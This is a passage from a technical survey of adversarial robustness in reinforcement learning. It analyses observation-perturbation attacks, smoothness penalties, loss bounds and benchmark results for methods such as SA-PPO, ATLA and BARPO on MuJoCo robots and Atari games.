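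No policy is best from every state. A policy that was would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, because always staying earns that much, so it could never move on there. If it had any chance of moving on after some observation, the adversary would show it that observation in states 2 and 3. The policy must therefore always stay, which earns nothing from state 1, where the coin flip earns 50.

The proof covers policies that use only the current observation. Zhang and colleagues suggest considering policies with memory or a different definition of "best" in future work. One simple alternative is to rank policies by their average return over the possible starting states. With finitely many states and actions, some policy always attains the highest average under attack, although a different mix of starting states may favour a different policy.

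### When the ordinary optimum is robust

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replied in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* that examples like this are rare in practice. They assume that the true state and every observation the adversary can show have the same optimal actions. Under this consistency assumption, the policy that is optimal without an adversary still takes the right action under attack, so it loses no reward. No policy can earn more, so an optimal robust policy exists and gives up no clean reward.

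Taken literally, the assumption is far too strong. If a queue of five cars must have the same best action as a queue of six, and six the same as seven, then the same light is best at every queue length. Similar chains of neighbours connect any two points in a continuous state space without gaps, so a task that satisfied the assumption everywhere would have one best action for all states and would not need observations.

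Li and colleagues therefore argue that violations are confined to few states. When $Q^*$, the action-value function of the optimal policy, is continuous, a violation can occur only within $\varepsilon$ of a state where two actions tie for best. They estimate that these states fill a share of the state space of order $\varepsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Their proof of that rate requires finitely many tied states, but two actions usually tie along a whole boundary. In a unit square with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the states near a single tied point fill about 0.8 per cent of the area, while those near a line of ties across the middle fill 10 per cent. With 100 inputs, the share near a single point is practically zero, while the share near a boundary across the middle is still 10 per cent.

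A longer version, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), restricts the adversary instead of the task. The adversary may show only observations with the same best action as the true state, so in the three-state example it could swap states 2 and 3 but could not disguise state 1. This removes the contradiction, but it also excludes the harmful errors, in which the observation suggests the wrong action. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) found that even where the two optima coincide, training against the strongest adversary tends to stop at robust policies with much lower clean reward.

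### A bound on the loss from noise

For a policy with a known Lipschitz constant, Bukharin and colleagues bound the loss without any assumption about the task beyond rewards between −1 and 1. As in the first section, their Lipschitz constant $L$ uses the summed absolute differences between action probabilities. If every observation error is at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$|V^{\pi}(s) - V^{\tilde\pi}(s)| \le \frac{2L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

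where $\tilde\pi$ is the same policy acting on wrong observations. The errors can differ from step to step. The proof compares two runs from the same state, one with exact observations and one with errors:

1. By the definition of $L$, an error changes the action probabilities in any state by at most $L\varepsilon$.
2. The observation affects the next state only through the action, so an error at one step changes the probabilities of the next state by at most $L\varepsilon$.
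3. Passing two distributions through the same transition probabilities cannot widen the gap between them. Each step with an error therefore adds at most $L\varepsilon$, and after $t$ steps the state probabilities differ by at most $tL\varepsilon$.
4. The expected reward at step $t$ can differ because the runs are in different states, which contributes at most $tL\varepsilon$, and because the current action differs, which contributes at most $L\varepsilon$. The total is at most $(t+1)L\varepsilon$.
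5. Discounting these differences and adding them up gives

$$L\varepsilon\,(1 + 2\gamma + 3\gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Bukharin and colleagues bound the two parts of step 4 separately, the first by $L\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ and the second by $L\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and then round the total up to the published bound of $2L\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. Adding the two parts exactly gives half that bound, so the factor of 2 is unnecessary. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from errors recurring at every step, and the other from each error's effects lasting for the rest of the run.

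Zhang and colleagues had already proved a similar theorem in terms of total variation distance. Let $D$ be the largest total variation distance between the policy's outputs at a true state and at any observation the adversary can show there. Their bound on the loss is

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|R|\;D.$$

The bound comes from a theorem in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) on the difference in return between two policies. The derivation drops a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from the theorem's first term. Restoring it gives a bound of $2\max|R|\,D/(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards within ±1, this raises the number that multiplies $D$ only from 19,802 to 20,000. Total variation is half the summed difference, so $D$ is at most $L\varepsilon/2$, and the corrected bound equals $L\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. The two theorems therefore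 give the same guarantee.

The theorem of Achiam and colleagues also allows $D$ to be an average over the states that the policy visits without an attack, with later visits given less weight. This form suits the averaged penalty used in training. Suppose the average worst-case KL divergence is 0.0018, as in the previous section's example of a policy that reacts sharply at one observation in a hundred. The average total variation distance is then at most 0.03, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ the loss in reward is at most 6, out of a possible 20.

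A trained network's true Lipschitz constant is hard to compute, but multiplying the norms of its weight matrices gives an upper bound. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, combine such a product with the SA-MDP theorem, including its uncorrected constant. Setting weights to zero can only lower the product, so they conclude that pruning never makes a policy less robust. Their proof shows only that the bound falls. For example, if two hidden units both copy the input and the output subtracts one from the other, the output is always zero. Pruning one of the connections makes the output follow the input, so the real sensitivity rises while the bound falls. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose.

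### How informative the bound is

With rewards between −1 and 1, no policy can lose more than $2/(1-\gamma)$, the difference between earning 1 at every step and earning −1 at every step. The published bound is below that maximum only if $L\varepsilon < 1-\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this requires that a perturbation change the action probabilities by less than 0.01 in total. The traffic controller in the first section, which raised the probability of a north–south green from 0.6 to 0.8 for one extra car, has an $L\varepsilon$ of at least 0.4, so the bound gives it no guarantee even at $\gamma = 0.9$.

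Part of the problem is that the proof lets the difference in reward grow with time, although it can never exceed 2 at any step. A sharper bound, which neither paper gives, takes this into account. Let $p = L\varepsilon/2$, the largest total variation distance that an error can cause. The random choices in the two runs can be matched so that, while both runs are in the same state, they take the same action with probability at least $1-p$. After $t+1$ decisions, the runs still agree with probability at least $(1-p)^{t+1}$. Once they separate, they differ by at most 2 in reward per step. Adding up the discounted differences gives a loss of at most

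$$\frac{2p}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma p)}.$$

For $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the bounds compare as follows:

| $\gamma$ | Largest possible loss | Published bound | Without the factor of 2 | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 4.1 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 1,000 | 500 | 144 |

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the published bound is five times the largest possible loss, so it is uninformative. The sharper bound is always below the largest possible loss, but it is still a weak guarantee at this $\gamma$, where it limits the loss to 144 out of a possible 200.

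No proof could improve on 144 without assuming more about the task, because in some tasks the loss equals the sharper bound exactly. One example is a car that earns 1 per step on the road and −1 per step forever once it leaves. With exact observations it always steers correctly, but the worst perturbation makes it leave the road with probability $p$ at each step. This example also confirms that the constant in Zhang and colleagues' theorem is too small, since with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $p = 0.001$ the car loses 0.198, while the printed bound is 0.182.

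In most tasks, mistakes are easier to recover from than in this one. A traffic light that gives green to the wrong road for a few seconds can correct itself at the next decision, and the queues soon return to normal. A policy can therefore be robust even when the bound is uninformative, because $L$, $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ alone don't determine how fragile it is.

When a model of the task is available, designers can calculate the loss directly. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) addresses the inverse problem of finding, for a fixed policy and a known model, the largest change in the observation probabilities that keeps the loss below a chosen limit. Inverting the general bound in the same way gives very strict requirements. At $\gamma = 0.99$ with $L = 1$, the bound guarantees a loss of at most 10 only if the observation errors are no larger than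 0.001.

### Smooth policies that are nearly optimal

Smoothness is of little use if every smooth policy performs badly. Bukharin and colleagues address this concern for smooth environments, where a small change in state only slightly changes the reward and the transition probabilities. If two states are a distance $x$ apart, then for the same action the rewards differ by at most $L_r x$, and the absolute differences between the next-state probabilities sum to at most $L_{\mathbb{P}}x$.

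In such an environment, the action-value function of any policy is smooth in the state, with Lipschitz constant

$$L_Q = L_r + \frac{\gamma L_{\mathbb{P}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first term is the change in the immediate reward. The second is the change in where the agent goes next, multiplied by the largest possible value of the next state, $1/(1-\gamma)$, and discounted by one step. If $L_r$ and $L_{\mathbb{P}}$ are both 0.1, then $L_Q$ is 1 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 10 at $\gamma = 0.99$. If the policy is also smooth, then its value function $V^\pi$ is smooth.

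Bukharin and colleagues cite simulated robots and pendulums as natural examples because physical laws are smooth, but their definition fails for the many such simulators that are deterministic. In these, two nearby states lead to two slightly different next states, each with probability 1. The summed difference between those distributions is 2, its maximum, however close the next states are. Random disturbances fix this by making the distributions overlap. If the disturbances have a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, shifting the next position by 1 centimetre changes the distribution by only 0.77. A definition based on how far the next state moves would suit deterministic simulators better. But the proof would then also need a smooth value function, and the value function can fail to be smooth when small differences between states grow faster than discounting shrinks them.

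For environments that do meet the definition, Bukharin and colleagues prove that a policy can be both smooth and close to optimal. They build it by applying a softmax to $Q^*$:

$$\pi_\eta(a\,|\,s) = \frac{\exp(\eta\,Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{b}\exp(\eta\,Q^*(s,b))}.$$

A large $\eta$ gives nearly all the probability to the best action, and reducing $\eta$ spreads it more evenly, so the probabilities shift gradually as the values change.

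The printed proof has a gap. It uses a tolerance, written $\kappa$ here because $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation radius, and has to show that the actions more than $\kappa$ worse than the best have a total probability of at most $\kappa$. Each of these actions has at most $\exp(-\eta\kappa)$ times the probability of the best action, so their total probability is at most $|\mathcal{A}|\exp(-\eta\kappa)$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. With the paper's choice of $\eta = \log|\mathcal{A}|/\kappa$, this bound is $|\mathcal{A}| \times 1/|\mathcal{A}| = 1$, which holds for any probability and so doesn't show that the total is at most $\kappa$.

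The theorem is nevertheless true, and the same $\eta$ works. The following repair, which is not in the paper, uses the log-sum-exp function. For any state, let $H$ be the entropy of the softmax policy, $-\sum_a \pi_\eta(a|s)\log\pi_\eta(a|s)$. Taking logarithms in the definition of the softmax and averaging over actions gives

$$\sum_a \pi_\eta(a|s)\,Q^*(s,a) = \frac{1}{\eta}\log\sum_a \exp(\eta\,Q^*(s,a)) - \frac{H}{\eta}.$$

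The log-sum-exp term is at least $\max_a Q^*(s,a)$, because the sum includes the best action. The entropy is at most $\log|\mathcal{A}|$. The policy's average action value is therefore at most $\log|\mathcal{A}|/\eta$ below the best, and the paper's choice of $\eta$ makes this bound equal to $\kappa$. An identity that Achiam and colleagues use gives the total lost return as the average loss per decision, over the states the policy visits, divided by $1-\gamma$. The total is therefore at most $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, half the original theorem's bound.

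The repair also improves the smoothness result. When the action values change at rates $v_a$, each softmax probability changes at the rate $\eta\,\pi_\eta(a|s)(v_a - \bar v)$, where $\bar v$ is the average rate under the policy. The absolute values of these changes add up to at most $\eta\max_a|v_a|$. No action value changes by more than $L_Q$ per unit of distance, so

$$L \le \eta L_Q = \frac{\log|\mathcal{A}|\;L_Q}{\kappa}.$$

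The published bound is $|\mathcal{A}|$ times larger because it sums the changes in all the action values instead of taking the largest. This is only a factor of two for two actions, but it is much larger for a team, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ counts joint actions. For the twenty traffic lights in the first section, $\log|\mathcal{A}|$ is about 14, while $|\mathcal{A}|\log|\mathcal{A}|$ is about 14.5 million.

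In the previous section's crossroads example, the two lights' values of −50.0 and −50.1 swap when the number of cars rises from nine to ten, so the optimal policy switches from north–south to east–west green. With $\kappa = 0.1$, $\eta$ is 6.93, and the softmax policy's probability of a north–south green falls from two-thirds to one-third. At nine cars, the softmax policy loses 0.033 on average by sometimes choosing the worse light, which is within the limit of 0.1.

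A neural network must also be able to represent such a policy. Bukharin and colleagues show that a wide enough network can approximate any target function whose derivatives up to some order $\alpha \ge 2$ are bounded, while keeping its Lipschitz constant close to 1 or below. For an error of $\tau$ and $d$ inputs, the required width grows roughly as $\tau^{-d/(\alpha-1)}$. With ten inputs and an error of 0.1, that is about 100 units for $\alpha = 6$ but ten billion for $\alpha = 2$, ignoring constant factors. The theorem does not show that training will find such a network.

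### The trade-off between smoothness and return

The last two results pull in opposite directions. A larger $\kappa$ makes the policy smoother and so less sensitive to noise, but also further from optimal. Adding the two losses bounds the gap between the softmax policy under attack and the optimal policy with exact observations:

$$\frac{\kappa}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\log|\mathcal{A}|\;L_Q\,\varepsilon}{\kappa\,(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

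Setting the derivative with respect to $\kappa$ to zero gives the best choice and the resulting bound:

$$\kappa^* = \sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{A}|\;L_Q\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}}, \qquad \text{loss} \le \frac{2\kappa^*}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\kappa^*$ the two losses are equal. The policy should be smoother when errors are larger, and the bound grows with the square root of $\varepsilon$. Take the environment above in which $L_r$ and $L_{\mathbb{P}}$ are 0.1, with two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, $\kappa^*$ is 0.59 and the loss is at most 11.8, where the largest possible loss is 20. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is again uninformative, because it is 1,177 and the largest possible loss is 200.

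A direct argument gives a much better guarantee, and for a policy that isn't smooth at all. Suppose the agent simply takes the best action according to $Q^*$ at the observation it receives. The true state is at most $\varepsilon$ away, so each action's value there differs by at most $L_Q\varepsilon$. The chosen action can therefore be at most $2L_Q\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. By the identity from Achiam and colleagues, the total loss is at most

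$$\frac{2L_Q\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the same environment this is 1 out of 20 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 out of 200 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The optimal policy may switch actions abruptly, but in a smooth environment it does so only where the actions have nearly equal values. The noise bound assumes that any change of action could be as harmful as driving off the road. The direct argument bounds the softmax policy's loss by $(\kappa + 2L_Q\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$, which is smallest when $\kappa$ is zero. The trade-off therefore comes from the noise bound, and an agent that knew $Q^*$ exactly would have no reason to smooth its policy.

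This also further supports the claim by Li and colleagues. In a smooth environment, the ordinary optimal policy is nearly robust even where their consistency assumption fails, because choosing the wrong action loses little reward when the actions have nearly equal value.

In practice, agents must learn $Q^*$, and their errors need not be smooth. If a learned function is within $e$ of $Q^*$ everywhere, the loss per decision grows by at most $2e$. A small average error does not guarantee this bound, as Li and colleagues prove with a constructed task. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the learned function recommends a terrible action in ten narrow spikes, centred at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If each spike is 0.0001 wide, the agent errs in only 0.1 per cent of states, and its clean reward may still be excellent. But every state is within 0.05 of a spike, so an adversary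 that can shift the observed state by 0.05 can trigger the terrible action anywhere.

The smoothness penalty is well suited to removing such spikes, because it is high wherever a policy acts well at the true state but very badly at an observation within $\varepsilon$ of it. In smooth environments, then, the best argument for the penalty is that it corrects errors in the learned policy.

### Tasks with thresholds

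The argument weakens when the environment is not smooth. Suppose a car must start braking fully at least 20 metres from a wall to stop in time, and its distance sensor can be wrong by 1 metre. With exact readings, the best policy drives on until 20 metres and then brakes. If the sensor reads 21 metres when the car is at 20, the car brakes too late and crashes. The value of driving on drops sharply at the threshold, so $L_Q$ is infinite or very large, and neither the softmax theorem nor the direct argument gives a useful guarantee.

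Bukharin and colleagues reply that many environments are smooth except in a small fraction of states. In a simulated lunar lander, for instance, the reward changes smoothly in flight, and only landing or crashing brings a lump sum. They also argue that an optimal policy with abrupt switches is usually fragile in a non-smooth environment, so a smooth policy may do better when observations are noisy, even if it does worse without noise.

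The braking example supports the second argument, since the policy that is optimal with exact readings crashes. The first argument is less convincing because a small fraction of states can determine most of the return. A lander spends nearly all its time in the air, but the outcome depends on the last moments before touchdown, when a small difference in height or speed can determine whether it crashes.

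A robust policy does not have to be smooth either. If the car brakes fully at any reading of 21 metres or less, it always starts braking in time and never from more than 22 metres away, so it gives up at most 2 metres of driving at full speed. The policy still switches abruptly at 21 metres, so the smoothness penalty there is as large as before. A smooth policy would also have to reach full braking by a reading of 21 metres, so it would have to start slowing down earlier. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that future methods could vary $\lambda$ with the state, which would allow a sharp switch at the braking point and smooth behaviour elsewhere.

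## Results with single agents

Most single-agent experiments use robots in a physics simulator called MuJoCo. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d and HalfCheetah have two, Ant has four, and Humanoid has a human shape. The robots earn reward mainly for moving forward, so one that falls over earns little and one that runs backwards can earn a negative total. The rewards below are average totals per episode, which is one run from start to finish.

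### The experiments of 2020

Shen and colleagues added the penalty to TRPO and DDPG and trained ten policies per task from different random starting weights, for 500,000 steps each. With the penalty, TRPO earned a higher average clean reward on Swimmer (a snake-like robot), HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and its results varied less between runs. On Swimmer and HalfCheetah, the penalty mainly improved the worst runs. The penalty also improved DDPG, whether applied to the actor or the critic.

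The comparison was somewhat biased towards the penalty. Shen and colleagues searched for the best perturbation radius and penalty weight but left all other settings at the toolkit's defaults, so they tried many configurations of the penalised version and only one of the plain version. When results are noisy, the best of several tends to look good even if no setting is better than the others.

They then added errors to the observations on Swimmer and HalfCheetah. Some errors were random, and others came from ten steps of gradient ascent on the change in the policy's output. As either kind of error grew, the smoothed policies lost reward more slowly than the plain ones. But training had used the same gradient search, so the test could miss weaknesses that training had also missed.

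Zhang and colleagues used stronger attacks. They took published settings already tuned for plain PPO, changed only the penalty weight, and called the result SA-PPO. The attacks could change each rescaled input by up to 0.075 on Hopper and Humanoid and 0.05 on Walker2d. They tested each agent with five attacks and reported the lowest reward. On Humanoid, the reward fell from 5,271 to 884 for plain PPO, but only from 6,624 to 6,074 for SA-PPO. On Walker2d, it fell from 4,620 to 914 for plain PPO and from 4,912 to 2,468 for SA-PPO. The penalty helped least on Hopper, where SA-PPO's reward fell from 3,523 to 1,403, a loss of 60 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for plain PPO. Because PPO's results vary a lot between training runs, Zhang and colleagues repeated the training at least 15 times per task. The median and both quartiles of reward under attack were higher with the penalty.

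The penalty also helped the other two algorithms, DDPG and DQN. Plain DDPG balanced an inverted pendulum perfectly for a reward of 1,000, but earned only 92 under attack. With the penalty and convex relaxation, it still earned 1,000 under attack. In the Atari game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, a plain DQN won every point on clean images and lost every point under attack. The penalised DQN won every point in both cases. Convex relaxation also guaranteed that no perturbation within the radius could change any of the penalised DQN's actions in the tested games. In another game, RoadRunner, this guarantee held for only 47.5 per cent of actions, although the attacks did not lower the reward there either.

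An older defence trains the agent on adversarially perturbed observations. In the 2020 experiments, attacking half of the training steps cut Hopper's clean reward from 3,168 to 174, and attacking all of them cut it to 6. These attacks searched for the observation with the lowest estimated state value. This estimate is the value of actually being in the observed state, so it does not measure the harm done by the action the agent takes in response to the false observation.

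This defence does not always make clean reward collapse. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained agents against a similar attack and got a clean reward of 2,755 on Hopper. These agents also lacked robustness, however, earning only 291 under the strongest attack, compared with 636 for plain PPO.

### Why results depend on the attack

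How well plain PPO holds up on Walker2d depends heavily on the attack. In the 2020 tests, it earned 4,620 without an attack, 4,480 with random errors, 4,469 under an attack that maximises the change in action, and 914 under another attack called Robust Sarsa. Without the Robust Sarsa test, the agent would have seemed hardly to need a defence.

The attack that maximises the change in action solves the same inner maximisation as the smoothness penalty, but the largest change is not always the most harmful. Suppose a car has a cliff on its left and a wide verge on its right, and a small position error can make it steer either three degrees right or two degrees left. The attack produces the turn to the right because it is larger, and the car ends up safely on the verge.

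Robust Sarsa learns an action-value function $Q$ by observing the fixed policy at work, then searches directly for the observation that makes the policy choose the action with the lowest value in the true state. The search follows the gradient of $Q$, which is misleading if $Q$ changes erratically with the action. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a smoothness penalty to $Q$, this time for small changes in the action.

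This attack would be short-sighted even with an exact $Q$, because $Q$ measures the return when the agent sees true observations from the next step on. An attacker that can interfere at every step may do better with a perturbation that does little immediate harm but leads the robot into a position where the next perturbation makes it fall.

### A learned adversary

When the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary decision problem, so reinforcement learning can train the adversary. Zhang and colleagues did this with PPO in 2021. Their adversary is a neural network that receives the true state and outputs a perturbation, which the code clips to the allowed size. Training it requires running the agent many times, but not access to the agent's weights or gradients.

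The table compares this adversary with the strongest of five other attacks in the same paper.

| Task | Agent | Clean | Strongest other attack | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 3,167 | 794 | 636 |
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 3,668 | 2,908 |
| Ant | PPO | 5,687 | 268 | −872 |
| Ant | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 |
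| HalfCheetah | PPO | 7,117 | 489 | −660 |
| HalfCheetah | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,283 | 3,028 |

The earlier attacks made the plain Ant and HalfCheetah agents stop, while the learned adversary made them run backwards. It also reduced the reward of the SA-PPO agents by a further 5 to 26 per cent, but they still did much better than plain PPO on every task.

Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks because a trained network may not find the worst perturbations. Tests by Li and colleagues in 2025 support this caution. An SA-PPO agent on Walker2d earned 3,356 under the learned adversary but only 997 under a newer attack called PA-AD. The PA-AD adversary learns which change of action would do the most harm, then uses a gradient step to find an observation that triggers it. This is often easier to learn because a robot usually has fewer action components than sensor inputs. But PA-AD is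 not always the stronger attack. Plain PPO on Hopper earned 823 under PA-AD and 79 under the learned adversary.

Learned attacks also need tuning for each agent. Andam and colleagues found that the training settings that produce the strongest adversary against one agent often produce a weak one against another. They therefore used 2,328 learned attackers per agent, where earlier studies had typically used 30 to 200. With a small set, an agent can seem robust only because the attackers were badly tuned. But with thousands of attackers, the lowest average score may be partly due to chance, so the strongest attacker should be retested in new episodes. These findings cast some doubt on SA-PPO's best result, the 6,074 on Humanoid, since neither the 2021 tests nor those of Li and colleagues included that robot.

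### Training against the learned adversary

Zhang and colleagues also built a defence called alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). It trains the adversary against a fixed agent, then the agent against a fixed adversary, and repeats. Against a fixed adversary, the agent faces a partially observable problem, so the full version uses an LSTM, a recurrent network that lets the agent remember past observations.

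A small grid world shows why memory can matter more than smoothness. The agent's policy is a table, which rules out jagged behaviour from a neural network, and it is optimal when observations are exact. An adversary that shifts the observed position by one cell can still make the agent hit traps repeatedly. A controller with eight memory states removes nearly all of the harm.

Combining ATLA with the smoothness penalty gave the best results on the robots. On Ant, the lowest reward over all attacks was 2,511 for SA-PPO, 716 for ATLA with memory, and 3,765 for ATLA with memory and the penalty. On HalfCheetah, the corresponding figures were 3,028, 2,485 and 4,806. On Walker2d, the penalty raised ATLA's result only from 3,219 to 3,239. Memory alone was no defence, since a plain PPO agent with an LSTM earned −513 on Ant and −886 on HalfCheetah. Each figure comes from the agent with median robustness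 out of 21.

Andam and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why the penalty combines well with other defences. They derived upper bounds on the reward lost to an attack for two of them, RADIAL and WocaR-RL. RADIAL trains on a pessimistic estimate of the ordinary loss, and WocaR-RL favours actions with a high estimated value under attack. Both bounds contain the method's own training term plus the total variation distance between the policy's outputs with and without the attack. The smoothness penalty reduces this distance, but lowering an upper bound does not guarantee that the agent loses less reward. The result also does not cover ATLA.

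ATLA roughly doubles the amount of training because the adversary needs its own experience. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* avoids this with Advis, a method that uses the agent's existing runs to estimate its reward under attack. Convex relaxation bounds how far an attack could lower the probability of each good action or raise that of each bad one. Advis then reweights the recorded runs as if the agent had acted with these worst-case probabilities. If the agent takes a good action with probability 0.5 and an attack could lower this to 0.4, the action multiplies the run's weight by 0.8. Ten such actions reduce the weight to 0.11, so the estimate captures harm that builds up over time. Weights this small also make the estimate noisy, so Andam and colleagues use short stretches of each run and increase the radius gradually. They report higher worst-case reward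 than earlier methods.

Algorithms that reuse stored experience can also reduce the number of training steps needed. With the smoothness penalty, the best method in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) scored 6,719 on Ant without an attack and 2,757 under the strongest attack, after 3 million steps. A competing method that also used the penalty took 13 million steps and scored 6,351 without an attack and −354 under the strongest.

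### Why robust training stops at worse policies

Training against the strongest adversary tends to stop at policies with low clean reward, even when attacks cannot disguise the best action and the same policy is optimal with and without them. Li and colleagues (2025) argue that this low reward is mostly a failure of optimisation rather than a necessary consequence of robustness.

The table shows the clean reward and then the lowest reward under six attacks, for the median of 17 trained agents. BARPO is the remedy Li and colleagues propose.

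| Task | Plain PPO | Strongest adversary in training | SA-PPO | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training against the strongest adversary cut clean reward by 32 to 72 per cent. It also gave a lower worst-case reward than SA-PPO on three of the four tasks, although it is designed to maximise worst-case reward. This supports the view that training gets stuck, because if the low clean reward were only a trade-off for robustness, this method should have been the most robust.

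Li and colleagues explain how robust training can get stuck at a worse policy. Policy-gradient training makes small improvements and stops at a stationary policy, where no small change in the parameters raises the objective. Suppose policies A, B and C lie in a row and earn 40, 70 and 100 without attacks, but 38, 10 and 95 under the strongest attack. Ordinary training can climb from A through B to C. Robust training that starts at A stays there because moving to B would lower its objective, even though C earns more than A both with and without attacks. The strongest adversary lowers the objective most where policies are fragile, which creates valleys in the objective between robust policies. The weakness of ordinary training is that its objective is the same for a robust policy and a fragile one if they earn the same reward without attacks.

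The evidence for the valleys comes mainly from tiny tasks. In one, training from about a third of the starting policies ended at a poor stationary policy. Li and colleagues also prove that in some tasks, removing a single policy splits the set of robust policies in two, but they do not show that this is typical for robots. The attacks on the robots could use any perturbation within the radius, including ones that change the best action, so part of the trade-off may be real.

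BARPO trains the agent against a weaker adversary, which chooses the perturbation that most changes the policy's output, as measured by KL divergence, instead of the one that most lowers the return. The smoothness penalty uses the same search, but in BARPO the agent learns from the reward it earns while acting on the perturbed observations. In the example, policy B might earn 50 under this milder attack, and training could then pass through it to reach C. BARPO also mixes some training without attacks into the objective. It has the nested form of the Stackelberg games in a later section, but treats the perturbation as fixed when updating the policy.

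A theorem in the paper supports the use of KL divergence, but only indirectly. When an adversary takes small steps to lower the return, the return falls by an amount at least proportional to the KL divergence that those steps cause. The theorem does not apply to BARPO's adversary, which maximises the divergence itself, and the cliff example shows that the two kinds of perturbation can differ.

BARPO had the highest worst-case reward of all the methods compared, including RADIAL and WocaR-RL, on all four tasks. Its lead over the next best method was 154 per cent on Walker2d, 40 per cent on HalfCheetah and 20 per cent on Ant, but only 4 per cent on Hopper.

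Li and colleagues also tested the two changes separately. Training with only the milder adversary raised clean reward by 75 to 156 per cent over training with the strongest adversary. Mixing ordinary training with the strongest adversary also restored clean reward, to slightly above BARPO's on three tasks. But BARPO's worst-case reward was 193 per cent higher than this mixture's on HalfCheetah and 138 per cent higher on Ant. Either change can recover much of the lost clean reward, and the milder adversary accounts for most of the extra robustness on those two robots.

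### Attacks that leave the task achievable

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) also weakens the adversary, but by a different amount in each state. In one example, an agent has to cross a narrow bridge to reach the reward. Even large errors in open country leave it time to recover, but the same errors on the bridge make crossing impossible, so the agent never reaches the reward and has nothing to learn from. A single radius for all states is therefore too large in some places or too small in others.

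Their rule limits each attack by the return that remains possible. Let $Q_{\text{clean}}$ be the best achievable return without an attack, and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ the best achievable return under the worst allowed attack. An attack is permitted only if an agent that adapts to it can still achieve at least

$$Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,(Q_{\text{clean}} - Q_{\text{worst}}).$$

With values of 100 and 20 and $\alpha = 0.6$, at least 68 must remain achievable. $\alpha$ also determines how much clean return the agent gives up for safety. Roughly, the agent prefers a safer route if the gain in the worst case is more than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the clean return it loses. At $\alpha = 0.6$ that factor is 1.5, so a detour that loses 10 in clean return must gain more than 15 in the worst case.

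Because the best achievable returns are unknown for a real task, Schott and colleagues train a critic to predict the return a slowly updated copy of the agent would earn under attacks of different sizes. At each step, the method finds the largest size that satisfies the rule and draws a random size based on it, so the agent also faces weaker and occasionally stronger attacks.

The HalfCheetah tests trained an already trained agent for another 30 million steps. Agents that trained with one fixed attack size did well against that size but poorly against much smaller or larger ones. Agents that trained with random sizes were robust to a wider range. The best reward-preserving agent, with $\alpha = 0.6$, earned more reward than the random-size agent at every attack size and without an attack.

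This is early evidence from one robot and three training runs per setting. The attacks followed the critic's gradient, and the earlier results show that learned adversaries can be much stronger. Schott and colleagues did not compare their method with the smoothness penalty. The bridge argument still applies to the penalty, because a fixed radius and weight require the same smoothness on the bridge as in open country.

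### The cost in clean reward

The smoothness penalty has raised clean reward in some cases and lowered it in others. The results in the table come from the 2020 and 2021 papers by Zhang and colleagues and the 2025 paper by Li and colleagues. The DDPG agents used Langevin search.

| Task and algorithm | Year | Plain | With penalty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, DDPG | 2020 | 1,870 | 3,318 | +77% |
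| Ant, DDPG | 2020 | 1,487 | 2,186 | +47% |
| Humanoid, PPO | 2020 | 5,271 | 6,624 | +26% |
| Hopper, DDPG | 2020 | 3,302 | 3,068 | −7% |
| Ant, PPO | 2021 | 5,687 | 4,292 | −25% |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 2021 | 7,117 | 3,632 | −49% |
| Ant, PPO | 2025 | 5,381 | 5,367 | −0.3% |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 2025 | 5,048 | 4,780 | −5% |

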